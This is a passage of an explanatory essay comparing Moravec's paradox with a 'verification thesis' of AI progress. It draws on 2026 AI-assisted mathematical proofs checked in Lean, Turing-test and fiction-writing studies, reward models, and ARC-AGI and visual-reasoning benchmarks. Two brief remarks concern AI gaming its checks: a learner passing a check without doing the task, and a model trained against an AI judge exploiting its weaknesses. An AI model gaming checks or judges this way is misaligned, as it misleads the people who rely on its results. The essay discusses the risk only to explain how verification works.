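The determinant is −2 everywhere. But the inputs (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) both give (−1/4, 0, 0), as anyone can confirm with school arithmetic. For the second input, the last line is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2, which is zero. Computing the determinant takes longer but needs only standard calculus. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) confirms all of this in Isabelle, another proof checker, and notes that Lean versions appeared the same day.

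Finding the formula was much harder. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, argued that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find it. According to *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026), the determinant of a general formula of this size has 1,329 terms that must all cancel, and there are only 360 coefficients to adjust to make that happen. People could have checked this counterexample in an afternoon at any time since 1939, but the conjecture survived for 87 years because nobody had come up with the right candidate.

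It's still not clear how Claude found its counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture. Arno van den Essen (2026), who had worked on the conjecture since 1985, wrote *An elementary way to find a counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* to show how someone could have found one without AI, using only elementary mathematics. This makes it a little more surprising that people had missed the counterexample.

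### The Riemann hypothesis

By autumn, the largest results came with formal proofs. De Toffoli and Duede (2026) recount in *After Math* that on 8 September OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. The problem is whether the equations for a flowing liquid can break down by predicting infinite speeds. According to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), OpenAI had written its results fully in Lean.

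On 20 November Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, is that all the points where the zeta function equals zero, apart from a well-understood set, lie on a single line. This determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Alpöge suggested much of the approach, and Claude worked out a large part of the argument. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) described the proof as enormous and available only in Lean. It had about 17 million lines. A person who spent five seconds on each would need almost 12 working years to read it.

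Computers checked the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis within a day. One of the checkers that Sutherland (2026) lists in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* took three minutes and 15 seconds to check the exported proof.

A learner can pass a check without doing the task, so mathematicians had to rule out the possibility that the files had fooled Lean or proved something else. On the day of the announcement, Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, warned that experts would still need to confirm what the theorem in the files stated. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how they did this:

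- **The statement:** Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis, which specialists had vetted. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) had described it the year before, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof.
- **The files:** dozens of people ran them on their own computers and got the same result, without errors.
- **The match:** volunteers copied the statement into a separate file, and two programs confirmed that the proof was a proof of exactly that.
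- **The logic:** several checkers, by different people and in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of them come with a formal proof that they can't accept a false one.

Few other kinds of work have a check that matches the task this closely. People only had to judge whether one short definition was right, and computers did the rest. A robot developer has no short definition of a well-folded shirt.

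The check covers only whether the proof is correct, but mathematicians also want to know why a theorem is true. Five days later Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed that it passed the same kinds of test. A computer can measure length and correctness, and the proof was correct from the start and quickly became shorter. Understanding it took longer. Rubinstein also used AI to write a guide for human readers, but the second draft, at 265 pages, still relied on 13 assumptions that it didn't prove. This is what we would expect from the verification thesis, since no program can check whether an explanation has made sense to anyone.

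It is less certain how much formal checkers contributed to training these models, because OpenAI and Anthropic have published much less about this than Google DeepMind did about AlphaProof. The 2026 results show that a formal checker can verify a finished proof, but AlphaProof is still better evidence that a system can learn from a checker.

### Moravec's order

Machines beat a human score on an object-recognition test in 2015 but did not reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad until 2025. Moravec's paradox predicts the opposite order, because vision evolved long before mathematical reasoning.

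Moravec's defenders can reasonably reply that he wrote about checkers and intelligence tests, not research mathematics. The Logic Theorist and SAINT fit his description well. But he explained their success by the recent origin of abstract thought in general, and that reason applies to the Riemann hypothesis as much as to freshman calculus. If his account covers only easy reasoning, it needs a way to predict which reasoning will be easy.

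The human standards also differ, since the score on photographs came from one practised person, while a gold medal goes to about one in twelve of the best young mathematicians in the world. School mathematics might be a fairer comparison. In 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 on the mathematics part of the SAT, the American college entrance test. That shortens the gap from ten years to eight, but the order is still the reverse of what Moravec's paradox predicts. Moravec could answer that computers had been far better than people at calculation since the 1950s, and that their difficulty was in understanding the questions.

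Moravec's best defence may be his remark that conscious reasoning is a thin veneer over much older knowledge. The conscious part of mathematics is the explicit rules for getting from one line to the next, which programmers had mechanised in proof checkers by the late 1960s. It took another half-century to mechanise the sense of which line to try, which mathematicians use constantly and find hard to describe. That remark fits the history much better than the claim that abstract thought is easy. But it also implies that mathematics draws on old abilities as well as new ones, so the evolutionary account no longer clearly predicts that mathematics would be easy for machines.

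## Fluent conversation and good writing

Machines could converse and write fluently years before a robot could fold a shirt. The verification thesis seems to predict that they would learn conversation and prose late, since no program can reliably tell whether a reply is tactful or a paragraph is well written. Moravec's paradox doesn't obviously explain this early fluency either, because children learn to talk without lessons, and skills that come so easily to people are supposed to be hard for machines.

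### Telling people from machines

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a test in which a questioner exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, each trying to convince the questioner that it is the human. The machine passes if questioners can't reliably pick out the person. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports the results of running this test with 126 undergraduates and 158 people recruited online. The questioner chatted with the person and the machine at the same time on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose one as the human and gave a reason. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the questioner and four as the person being questioned.

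The researchers gave the language models either a short instruction to convince the questioner that they were human, or a longer one that added the persona of a fairly introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. They also included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to make sure that questioners could spot a weak opponent. They later repeated the experiment with 205 new participants and 15-minute conversations, using GPT-5 because OpenAI had retired GPT-4.5. The table shows how often questioners mistook each machine for the human.

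| System | 5 minutes | 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with the persona | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5 with the persona | not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with the persona | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without it | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5 without it | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |

Questioners picked GPT-4.5 as the human over a real person far more often than the 50% expected from guessing. Jones and Bergen suggest that GPT-4.5 matched people's idea of a human better than the actual humans did. They add that the human witnesses might have done as well if someone had also told them to play an introverted 19-year-old.

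Only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, while 61% included small talk. Not knowing something was one of the best clues that a witness was human. Asking about human experiences was one of the least useful strategies, possibly because the models were trained on so many descriptions of being in love or feeling the wind on one's face.

If models converse well because they have read so much, they should do worse in a language with less text. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, preregistered that prediction and tested it in Finland. Finnish text is relatively scarce, and everyday Finnish differs greatly from the formal language used in most public writing. ChatGPT 5.2 still passed. In 36 games, the judges' final verdicts were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times. Judges did worst when they relied on language, because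 they treated colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human and the model could write it.

The experiment probably had too few games to detect judges who could pick out the human 60% of the time. The result is still a problem for a simple version of the data account, in which less text means less skill. A defender could reply that Finnish text is scarce only compared with English. If a thousandth of a model's training text were Finnish, a person would still need about a century to read it. Much of what a model learns from English probably carries over to Finnish as well.

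Text may not cover everything people talk about. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a model handled climbing slang and facts fluently but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. Perhaps climbers can judge what someone says about fear on a rock face better than strangers can judge what someone says about love.

Imitating a particular person is a harder test. In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) used ten years of personal messages to build a system that imitated one of the researchers. Friends and colleagues chose the real researcher over the system in 13 of 20 rounds. When the choice was between the system and a friend posing as the researcher, they chose the system in 7 of 10. Neither result is distinguishable from chance, so it remains open whether the system can pass for the researcher.

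Training a model with Turing tests would also take a lot of human time. A million five-minute games would take questioners about 83,000 hours, or 42 working years, and the human witnesses just as long.

### Scoring the next word

Language models became fluent through a much cheaper exercise, predicting the next word of existing text. Suppose a message says "My grandmother died last week" and the reply begins "I'm so". The network gives a probability to every word it knows. (Real models predict tokens rather than whole words, but the principle is the same.)

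| Possible next word | Probability | Penalty if this word came next |
|---|---|---|
| sorry | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| tired | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| relieved | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| all other words together | 0.07 | depends on the word |

The penalty is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave the word that came next. If that word was "sorry", the penalty is small, and training raises the probability of "sorry" slightly. If it was "relieved", the penalty is 4.61, and training makes "relieved" more probable in similar contexts. Over trillions of words, the network can lower its average penalty only by learning grammar, facts and how people usually respond to bad news.

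The scoring program only compares the network's prediction with what somebody wrote, and does not assess whether "relieved" was tactless, honest or a joke.

### Can the verification thesis be wrong?

If this score counts as verification, the thesis covers all of machine learning and can't predict that any task will be learned before another, because networks always train on some score of this kind. Language would be among the most verifiable tasks, since a computer can calculate the score almost instantly for any text, in parallel, and the score distinguishes a near miss from a wild guess. But a robot that copies demonstrations also gets an automatic score, for how far its movement was from the person's, so folding a towel would be as easy to verify as chatting.

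If the score doesn't count, fluent conversation is a clear exception to Wei's claim that ease of training is proportional to verifiability. Karpathy allows for such exceptions, saying that an unverifiable skill may come from imitation or from the "neural net magic of generalization". But he doesn't explain which skills will come that way, whereas the data account predicts early success wherever people have already recorded a great many examples.

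It makes more sense not to count the score, because it measures something other than the quality of the conversation. GPT-4.5 had the same training whether or not it received the persona. It had learned how introverted young people type by predicting words, but it didn't type that way until it was prompted to, even though it had been told it was taking a Turing test. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the models can appear human but may be less able to work out what that would take.

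A narrower version of the verification thesis still holds. When an automatic check measures the result itself and the learner succeeds at least occasionally, practice can quickly make it better than the examples it started from. Without such a check, a system can become roughly as good as its examples but will improve on them slowly, although a model trained on the work of millions of authors may be more versatile than any of them.

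This version would be false if a system that had only copied human prose wrote much better novels than any person has, or if a task stayed hard for years despite a fast, accurate check, plenty of attempts and a learner that sometimes succeeded. The half-century of slow progress after Automath doesn't refute it, because the provers of that time rarely succeeded at hard theorems and had no good way to learn from the checker.

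### Blind comparisons with professional writers

Fiction is a useful test because Erdil expected AI to write novels early, while Karpathy expects creative and strategic work to lag behind tasks whose results can be clearly checked.

Comparisons of human and AI writing have to hide who wrote each piece, because people rate creative writing lower when they think an AI wrote it. The University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware* reports this result from 16 experiments with 27,000 participants. The researchers tried changing the story's perspective, making the AI seem more human and presenting the work as a collaboration, but nothing reliably reduced the penalty.

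The most informative blind comparison is by Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*. They asked writers from leading American graduate programmes to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang, Margaret Atwood and Salman Rushdie. They gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the same instructions. Then 28 of the trained writers and 516 general readers compared pairs of passages without knowing which were by AI, and no writer judged their own work.

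The trained writers strongly preferred the human passages. A companion study, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), found this preference in 82.7% of comparisons. General readers tended to prefer the AI passages and thought they were better written.

The researchers then took 30 of the authors and fine-tuned GPT-4o on each one's complete works. This reversed the experts' verdict. Experts now had an estimated 58% chance of choosing the AI passage for its quality, and general readers had a 70% chance. For faithfulness to the author's style, the chances were 74% and 80%. An AI-writing detector that had caught 97% of the earlier passages caught only 3% of these.

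Fine-tuning used ordinary next-word prediction, and nobody scored the models' output for quality during training. Karpathy considers this a weaker way to train, but it was enough for the models to beat trained writers in the judgment of other trained writers. The amount of text made little difference. The median cost of $81 implies about three million tokens per author, and models trained on more text did no better than those trained on less. Three million tokens is a tiny amount compared with pretraining, so choosing the right examples seems to have mattered more than having many of them.

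The result is consistent with the narrower thesis, because the human competitors were imitating the authors too. The experiment shows that a model can copy Han Kang's style better than a talented graduate can, but not that it writes as well as she does or could have developed that style without her books.

General readers also favour AI in studies of complete short stories. Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026) describes an experiment by Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg in which 1,682 people each read six short stories, with labels that were sometimes false. They rated the AI stories 6% higher for quality and 8% higher for how engaging they were. When readers saw one story of each kind and were asked which one a human wrote, they were right 40% to 52% of the time, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. The fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence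 set up a contest between four established authors, including himself, and ChatGPT 5. *AI Defeats Bestselling Authors* describes how 964 readers, mostly Lawrence's fans, rated the eight stories.

### Novels and companies

Writing a novel is a much larger job than writing a 450-word passage, because the writer has to keep characters, plot and themes consistent for hundreds of pages. One of the researchers behind the style experiment said in the University of Michigan's *When AI learns an author's voice, even experts prefer it* (2026) that the result would probably extend to longer work, because an author's voice shows up quickly. That may be true of voice, but imitating an author's voice doesn't ensure that the plot stays consistent.

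*AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) found that people already use AI models to generate fiction for their own enjoyment, but concluded that limited length, poor coherence and sameness kept the models from replacing novels for now. *StoryScope* (2026) measured this sameness by comparing the narrative choices in 51,336 stories by five AI models with those in human stories. The five models resembled one another closely, and a classifier could distinguish their stories from human ones with a score of 93.9 out of 100, even after editing had removed stylistic differences.

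Sameness is a serious fault in a novelist, even though being recognisable doesn't make a single story bad. A reader who rates one story at a time can't notice it. The thousandth story about a lighthouse keeper's grief may be as good as the first, and both will get the same mark if each is checked separately.

Publishing offers some evidence on the other side. In March 2026, Hachette withdrew the horror novel *Shy Girl* after a report that about 78% of it was AI-generated. If that estimate was right, mostly machine-written prose had got past a major publisher's editors, though it's unclear how much a person had shaped it. Most acknowledged successes involve less AI. Yu notes in *Award-Winning AI Literature* that three of the four winners in the general division of Japan's Hoshi short-story award in 2026 had used AI, one of them apparently only to name a fictional disease.

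Both forecasts are right if AI masters mathematics first, novels second and plumbing third, because Erdil compares novels mainly with plumbing and surgery, while Karpathy compares creative work with mathematics and code. The evidence so far points to that order. But Erdil also listed novels alongside mathematics, and AI has progressed further in mathematics than in fiction. It has proved theorems that no mathematician had managed to prove, while its best results in fiction are short pieces that beat those of good writers. This difference favours the narrower verification thesis.

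There is much less evidence about management, and the best-known experiments involve very small businesses. In early 2025 Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, published Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a model runs a vending machine for months by ordering stock and setting prices. The best model ended with more money on average than the one person who tried it, but in some runs models misread a delivery date and never recovered. That spring, Andon Labs and Anthropic let a Claude model run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop lost money, partly because the model sold metal cubes below cost and gave discounts to employees who asked.

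Models have improved greatly since then, and a vending machine is an unusually easy business to check. Its bank balance is a clear score, and a simulator can restart it as often as needed, just as it can restart a fallen robot. Good results in such a simulator would fit the verification thesis but be weak evidence about the senior managers in Erdil's forecast, whose decisions nobody can rerun. The forecast is also hard to test because Erdil expected those managers to keep their titles.

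### Ratings and grading criteria as noisy checks

Developers do have ways to score whole replies and stories. For chatbots, people usually read two replies to the same request and choose the better one. A second network, called a reward model, learns to give each reply a number that predicts these choices. The standard formula puts the chance that people prefer the first reply at 1/(1 + *e*^(−*d*)), where *d* is the first reply's number minus the second's. A difference of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance, and a difference of 3 to 95%. Reinforcement learning then uses these numbers as its scores. Like the network that scored the laundry robot's movements, the reward model lets developers use a limited number of human verdicts millions of times.

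This made chatbots much better. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the replies of a model trained on demonstrations and such comparisons to those of the original GPT-3, which was over a hundred times larger. But GPT-3 could already write fluent English. The ratings mainly taught models to do what users asked, which made their fluency useful.

Ratings work less well for literary quality, because readers disagree about it. Before any fine-tuning, Chakrabarty and colleagues asked experts and general readers which of two passages was better written. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.41 among the experts and 0.08 among the general readers.

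Collecting more ratings can correct random errors, but it can't settle a difference in taste. If each reader picks the better passage 55% of the time, a majority of 101 readers would be right about 84% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 almost always. But general readers liked the prompted AI prose that experts rejected, so a model trained on a million general readers' choices would become very good at writing what the experts disliked. This may be partly why ChatGPT's usual voice is, in the novelist Vauhini Vara's words, "polite, predictable, inoffensive, upbeat".

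A reader's judgement can also change with reflection. Sathya, Huang and Cheng (2026), in *Evaluation Framework for AI Creativity*, asked 115 readers to judge the creativity of stories immediately and again after reflection. The second judgements differed substantially from the first, and so did how much readers agreed with each other. A developer would have to decide which set of judgements to train on.

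Written grading criteria break a vague question into smaller ones. For fiction, the criteria in *HoWToBench* (2026) include whether the plot has gaps, whether the characters change for good reasons and whether the themes have depth. An AI judge can apply such a list to thousands of stories in the time a person takes to read one.

*Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026) compared an AI judge with human readers on 15 long stories, five from each of three writing systems. On average, the judge scored the stories 5.7 points out of 100 higher than the readers did. Its ranking of the stories had a correlation of 0.55 with theirs, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The judge and the readers ranked the three systems in the same order, though the readers' scores for the second and third systems were less than half a point apart. The readers differed from one another by an average of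 7.5 points on plot and nine on style, so no judge could have matched them all closely.

Some checks of AI judges are easier to pass. In *From Personas to Plot* (2026), an experiment with AI-written stories of 20 and 100 pages, the researchers read a sample of an AI editor's comments and decided whether each was justified. This is quicker than grading a hundred-page story from scratch, but it has the same weakness as the yes-or-no labels in ImageNet. People may accept a reasonable comment without noticing what the editor missed.

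AI judges also have biases. Like people, they favour text that they attribute to a human writer, as the title of *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025) indicates. A model trained against a judge will learn to exploit such weaknesses, so a judge that is good enough to compare two systems may not be good enough to train on for long.

### How recent is language?

Language is probably a few hundred thousand years old, though estimates vary widely, and writing is only about 5,000 years old. Vertebrates have had eyes for about 500 million years. Erdil argues that, given this history, it is unsurprising that fluent chatbots arrived before autonomous robots. Machines mastered chess in the 1990s, conversation in the early 2020s and laundry in 2026, which matches his order of difficulty from chess up to muscle control.

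He wrote this in December 2024, when chatbots were already fluent, so only the part about robots was a forecast. Vision is also a problem for the account. Sight is far older than speech, yet machines passed a human score at recognising objects in 2015, years before they could hold a good conversation.

Erdil treats small differences between people at a skill as a sign of strong selection, which creates another difficulty. Nearly every adult speaks a language fluently, so by this measure conversation looks more like walking than chess and should have been hard to automate. Great novelists are much rarer than fluent speakers, so fiction should have been automated well before small talk. Instead, machines learned small talk first, or at about the same time as short fiction. The data account would predict this, since machines learn both from the same supply of text.

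Moravec's defenders can fairly point out that the Turing test covers only typed messages. People were reading faces, hearing anger in a voice and taking turns long before anyone could write, and other primates do some of this without words. The split screen removed all of it, and the software delayed the machines' replies so that their speed wouldn't give them away.

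## Visual puzzles that people find easy

Some visual puzzles are better than photographs or prose for testing Moravec's evolutionary account against the verification thesis. People solve these puzzles easily by looking, so on Moravec's account they should be hard for machines. But a program can check the answers exactly, so the verification thesis predicts that machines will master them soon after developers start trying.

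The best-known puzzles of this kind come from ARC-AGI, a series of tests that the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and each pair shows a grid before and after a change. The solver has to work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require no schooling. They rely only on what psychologists call core knowledge, a basic grasp of objects, space, number and other agents. One hypothesis is that people are born with this knowledge.

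### A puzzle with nine squares

Here is a made-up puzzle in the same style. Every grid is three by three, and any square not given a colour is black.

1. In the first example, the top left square is red. Afterwards the whole left column is red.
2. In the second, the top middle square is blue. Afterwards the whole middle column is blue.
3. In the third, the centre square is yellow. Afterwards the centre and the square below it are yellow, and the square above is still black.

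The new grid has a green square at the top right and a red square halfway down the left column. In the examples, each colour spreads down to the bottom of its column. The first two examples would also fit a rule that fills the whole column, but in the third, the yellow didn't spread upwards. In the answer, the right column is green, the lower two squares of the left column are red, and the other four squares are black.

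A program can check a solution by comparing its nine squares with a stored answer. With ten colours to choose from, a random guess would pass the check once in a billion tries.

However, ARC-AGI is a poor test of eyesight because models usually receive the grids as rows of digits, with a number for each colour. The top row of the new grid would be 0 0 3. For a language model, the task is closer to reading a table than to seeing paint run down, as a person does.

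### How well people do

Whether people find ARC-AGI easy depends on who takes the test. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that two people scored 97% and 98% on the hidden puzzles of the first version, and that between them they solved every one. But *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) uses a human average of 64.2%, with a standard deviation of 22.8 points. By that measure, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 41%, would rank in the bottom 16% of people, while its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, scored above the average at 75%.

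Morris and colleagues use these figures to measure how uneven a model's abilities are. They express each score as a number of standard deviations above or below the human average, then calculate the spread of those numbers. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human average at competition mathematics and 1.02 below it on ARC-AGI puzzles, a spread of 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro had a spread of 0.91. Narayanan found this kind of measurement missing from discussions of Moravec's paradox, though two tasks are far too few to support any conclusions.

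For the second version, ARC-AGI-2, between two and ten members of the public attempted each puzzle, and the organisers kept only puzzles that at least two of them had solved. This rule ensures that some ordinary people can solve each puzzle, but not that most will, since a puzzle that eight out of ten people failed could have stayed in.

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the still grids with simple turn-based games, which *ARC-AGI-3* (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026) describes as abstract and unfamiliar. The player gets no instructions and has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. About 500 members of the public tried the games. For each level, the organisers set the human standard at the median number of actions taken by the people who finished it. To do well, a model has to learn a game about as quickly as a successful human player.

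### How long each version lasted

OpenAI's GPT-4o solved about 5% of the original puzzles in 2024. That December, an early version of o3, which had been trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length, scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with far more computation. It had also trained on many of the public puzzles, so those examples may have helped along with the reinforcement learning. Answers could be checked exactly since 2019, but as with mathematical proof, this was of little use until models were good enough to succeed sometimes.

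Greg Kamradt is the president of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests. When he announced ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025, he said that plain language models scored 0% and that reasoning systems scored only in the single digits (quoted in Willison, 2025). The table shows the entries for the best-known models of 2026 in ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Model | Month in 2026 | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
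|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | June | 98.5% | 89.2% | not listed |
| GPT-5.6 | July | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 | September | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.09% |
| GPT-6.2 | November | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

The jump in ARC-AGI-3 scores between July and September is partly due to a change in the rules. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two ways of running the test. In the standard one, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes down. In the other, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from one request to the next. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the standard rules and up to 99.9% under the other rules. The July scores probably come from the standard rules, so the fairest comparison is between GPT-5.6's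 7.78% and GPT-6 Astra's 62.7%, which is still a gain of about 55 percentage points in eight weeks.

Kamradt described ARC-AGI as the only benchmark that deliberately looks for tasks that are relatively easy for people and hard for AI. Narayanan complained about this kind of skewed selection. Because of it, the tests can't show how common such tasks are, but they do show how long each set stayed hard for AI. Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose from single digits to over 95% in 20 months, and ARC-AGI-3 lasted less than six months. For future tests, ARC Prize is considering open-ended innovation and AI that improves itself, though hardly anybody finds these easy.

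### Memory, reasoning and code

GPT-6 Astra played the same games with the same training under both sets of rules, so the comparison serves as an experiment on what the model needed. At the highest reasoning setting, letting it keep its hidden reasoning raised its score from 62.7% to 98.6%. With that memory, longer reasoning made little difference, since even the lowest setting reached 96.7%. Under the standard rules, the setting mattered much more, but more reasoning did not always raise the score. The model scored 35.2% with reasoning switched off, 17.5% on low and 62.7% on maximum.

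Once it could remember, Astra also learned quickly. At the maximum setting, it beat the human standard on 96% of levels and used about half as many actions on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep learning faster than machines even after machines could finish the games. ARC Prize's analysis doesn't cover how OpenAI trained the model, so practice on similar games may partly explain the result.

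Few people would play the way Astra did. In its notes, it converted each game into a kind of algebra, with coordinates for the player, lengths for the moving parts and an ordered list of changes to make. A defender of Moravec can reasonably say that the model won by converting a visual game into symbols and reasoning about them, which is the kind of work Moravec thought suited machines.

In a separate trial, Astra could also write and run its own programs. For a maze game with guards, it wrote one program to find routes, another for combat, a third to predict where the patrols would go, and a fourth to compare those predictions with what happened. An independent system called Tycho took a similar approach in July. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, Tycho builds a working program of each game, tries to prove that program wrong, and uses it to plan. It scored 100% on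 the public games, which are easier to prepare for than the hidden ones.

These systems build their own verifiers. A game responds immediately to every move, so a wrong guess about its rules soon produces a wrong prediction. Sutton wanted something close to this in 2001, because robots at the time would repeatedly run into the same false doorway. But a game on a screen has a few exact rules and behaves consistently, which makes it much easier to model than a hallway.

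### Counting crossings and following lines

Tests that use real images are better evidence about perception. *Vision language models are blind* (Pooyan Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues, 2024) tested four models on whether two circles touched, how many times two lines crossed and which letter in a word was circled. The best model got about three-quarters of the answers right. The models did almost perfectly when the shapes were well apart, but failed when they were close together or overlapped. Small models still do poorly. The highest score on Wizwand's *Visual Reasoning on VLMsAreBlind* is 61.9, from an April 2026 entry for Qwen3-VL, a model with eight billion parameters.

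Models at first had even more trouble with clock faces. On ClockBench, a 2025 test with 180 clocks in varied designs, people read the time correctly in 89% of cases, compared with 13% for the best model.

*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) introduces a broader test, built from children's textbooks and tests of visual development. The test has 388 questions of 22 kinds, which require almost no knowledge or reading. Sixteen adults with university degrees took the whole test and averaged 94.1%. The table shows some of the scores from January 2026.

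| Task | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecting the ends of tangled lines | 89.5% | 13.2% | 31.6% |
| Mazes | 95.0% | 30.0% | 15.0% |
| Finding identical patterns | 80.0% | 14.7% | 8.8% |
| Counting stacked blocks | 100% | 20.5% | 15.9% |
| Continuing a logical pattern | 100% | 67.9% | 67.9% |
| All questions | 94.1% | 49.7% | 34.4% |

The models did best where they could state a rule, as in the logical pattern puzzles, and much worse where they had to follow a line or picture a hidden block. This is roughly what Moravec would have predicted.

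The comparison with children is less precise. Eighty pupils from one school, aged three, six, ten and twelve, took a short version with 20 questions. Most models did worse than the average three-year-old. Gemini 3 Pro did better than the three-year-olds but scored about 20 percentage points, or four questions, below the six-year-olds. So the youngest children must have found a fair number of questions hard, although Chen and colleagues describe the tasks as effortless even for three-year-olds.

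Scores have since risen quickly. In August 2026 Alibaba's Qwen team released Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small model that anyone can download. Without code, it scored 65.7% on BabyVision, up from 28.9% for its predecessor, Qwen3.6-27B. When it could write and run code to examine the pictures, it scored 85.6%.

### Why models miss what is in front of them

Researchers have proposed three main causes for these failures. The first is that models lose detail when they take in a picture. A typical model cuts the picture into small squares and turns each into a token, the same kind of unit it uses for words. If each token covers 28 by 28 pixels, a picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels becomes roughly 1,300 tokens. Two thin lines that cross inside one square share a token, and the network may record only that lines are present.

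A token probably has enough room for all the detail in a square, though. A square of that size has 2,352 colour values, and a token in Qwen3.8-27B is a list of 5,120 numbers. Which details are kept depends on what the network has learned, and the second cause is that it was trained on descriptions in words. Someone who writes a caption for a maze calls it a maze and doesn't list every turn, so learning to match pictures with captions does little to teach a network to keep track of where each line goes.

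Chen and colleagues favour a version of this explanation, in which models compress shapes into language and then reason about the description. In one of their examples, three tangled lines connect a plastic cup, a newspaper and an apple core to coloured bins. Gemini 3 Pro described each route in words ("curves down", "goes left"), switched lines at a crossing, and matched the cup and the apple core to each other's bins.

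Models still do badly on visual puzzles when they can draw their answers, which suggests that having to answer in words isn't the main problem. Chen and colleagues asked three image generators to mark their answers on the picture. The best got 18.3% right, and none solved a single maze. These scores aren't strictly comparable with those of models that answered in words, because the models and the questions were different.

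The third possible cause is that the model receives the detail but doesn't use it. In 2025 Stephanie Fu, Tyler Bonnen and colleagues ran an experiment to distinguish this from a loss of detail. They studied openly available models in which a vision network passes its output to a language model. They gave the same problems, such as judging depth and matching points between two pictures, to the whole model and to a simple program that read the answer directly from the vision network. The simple program did far better than the whole models, which scored close to chance.

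Fu and colleagues then looked for the stage at which the model failed. The visual information was still easy to recover at later stages, so it had not been lost. The wording of the questions didn't explain the failures either. They concluded that the language model wasn't using the information it had, and instead gave answers that its training on text made likely. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues similarly found that, in their own test, the vision networks' output contained enough information to answer the questions about lines and circles.

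For those tasks, at least, the machines' vision was adequate, but they had never learned to use it. This is a problem for the evolutionary account, which attributes the difficulty to seeing itself. It also makes fast progress less surprising, because developers can fix the problem with training, without inventing a new kind of vision.

### What the gains consist of

As of January, larger models and longer reasoning had improved BabyVision scores only slightly. Chen and colleagues tested Qwen models with 4 billion to 235 billion parameters, and the score rose only from 14.6% to 22.2%. Letting the largest model reason before answering added less than three percentage points.

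Running code adds much more, accounting for 20 of the 28 points that separated Qwen3.8-27B from the adults. The scores don't show whether the model is enlarging part of the picture, which would give each detail more tokens, or writing a program that follows dark pixels from one end of a line to the other. A pixel-following program wouldn't improve the model's own perception, and would be useless for tracing one cable through the tangle behind a desk. It would do part of an old skill by other means, so a defender of Moravec can fairly discount those 20 points. They are easier to reconcile with the verification thesis, which predicts only that machines will learn to produce answers that pass the check.

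The rise from 28.9% to 65.7% did not involve running code, so it's harder to dismiss. Qwen does not explain how it achieved this, but training on similar puzzles is an obvious possible explanation. A program can draw a million tangles of lines and record where each line ends, which gives a developer both training examples and an automatic way to check answers. Chen and colleagues collected 1,400 training questions themselves.

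The model's scores on other visual tests also rose, but by far less, which suggests that it had not simply become better at seeing.

| Test | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| BabyVision, without code | 28.9% | 65.7% |
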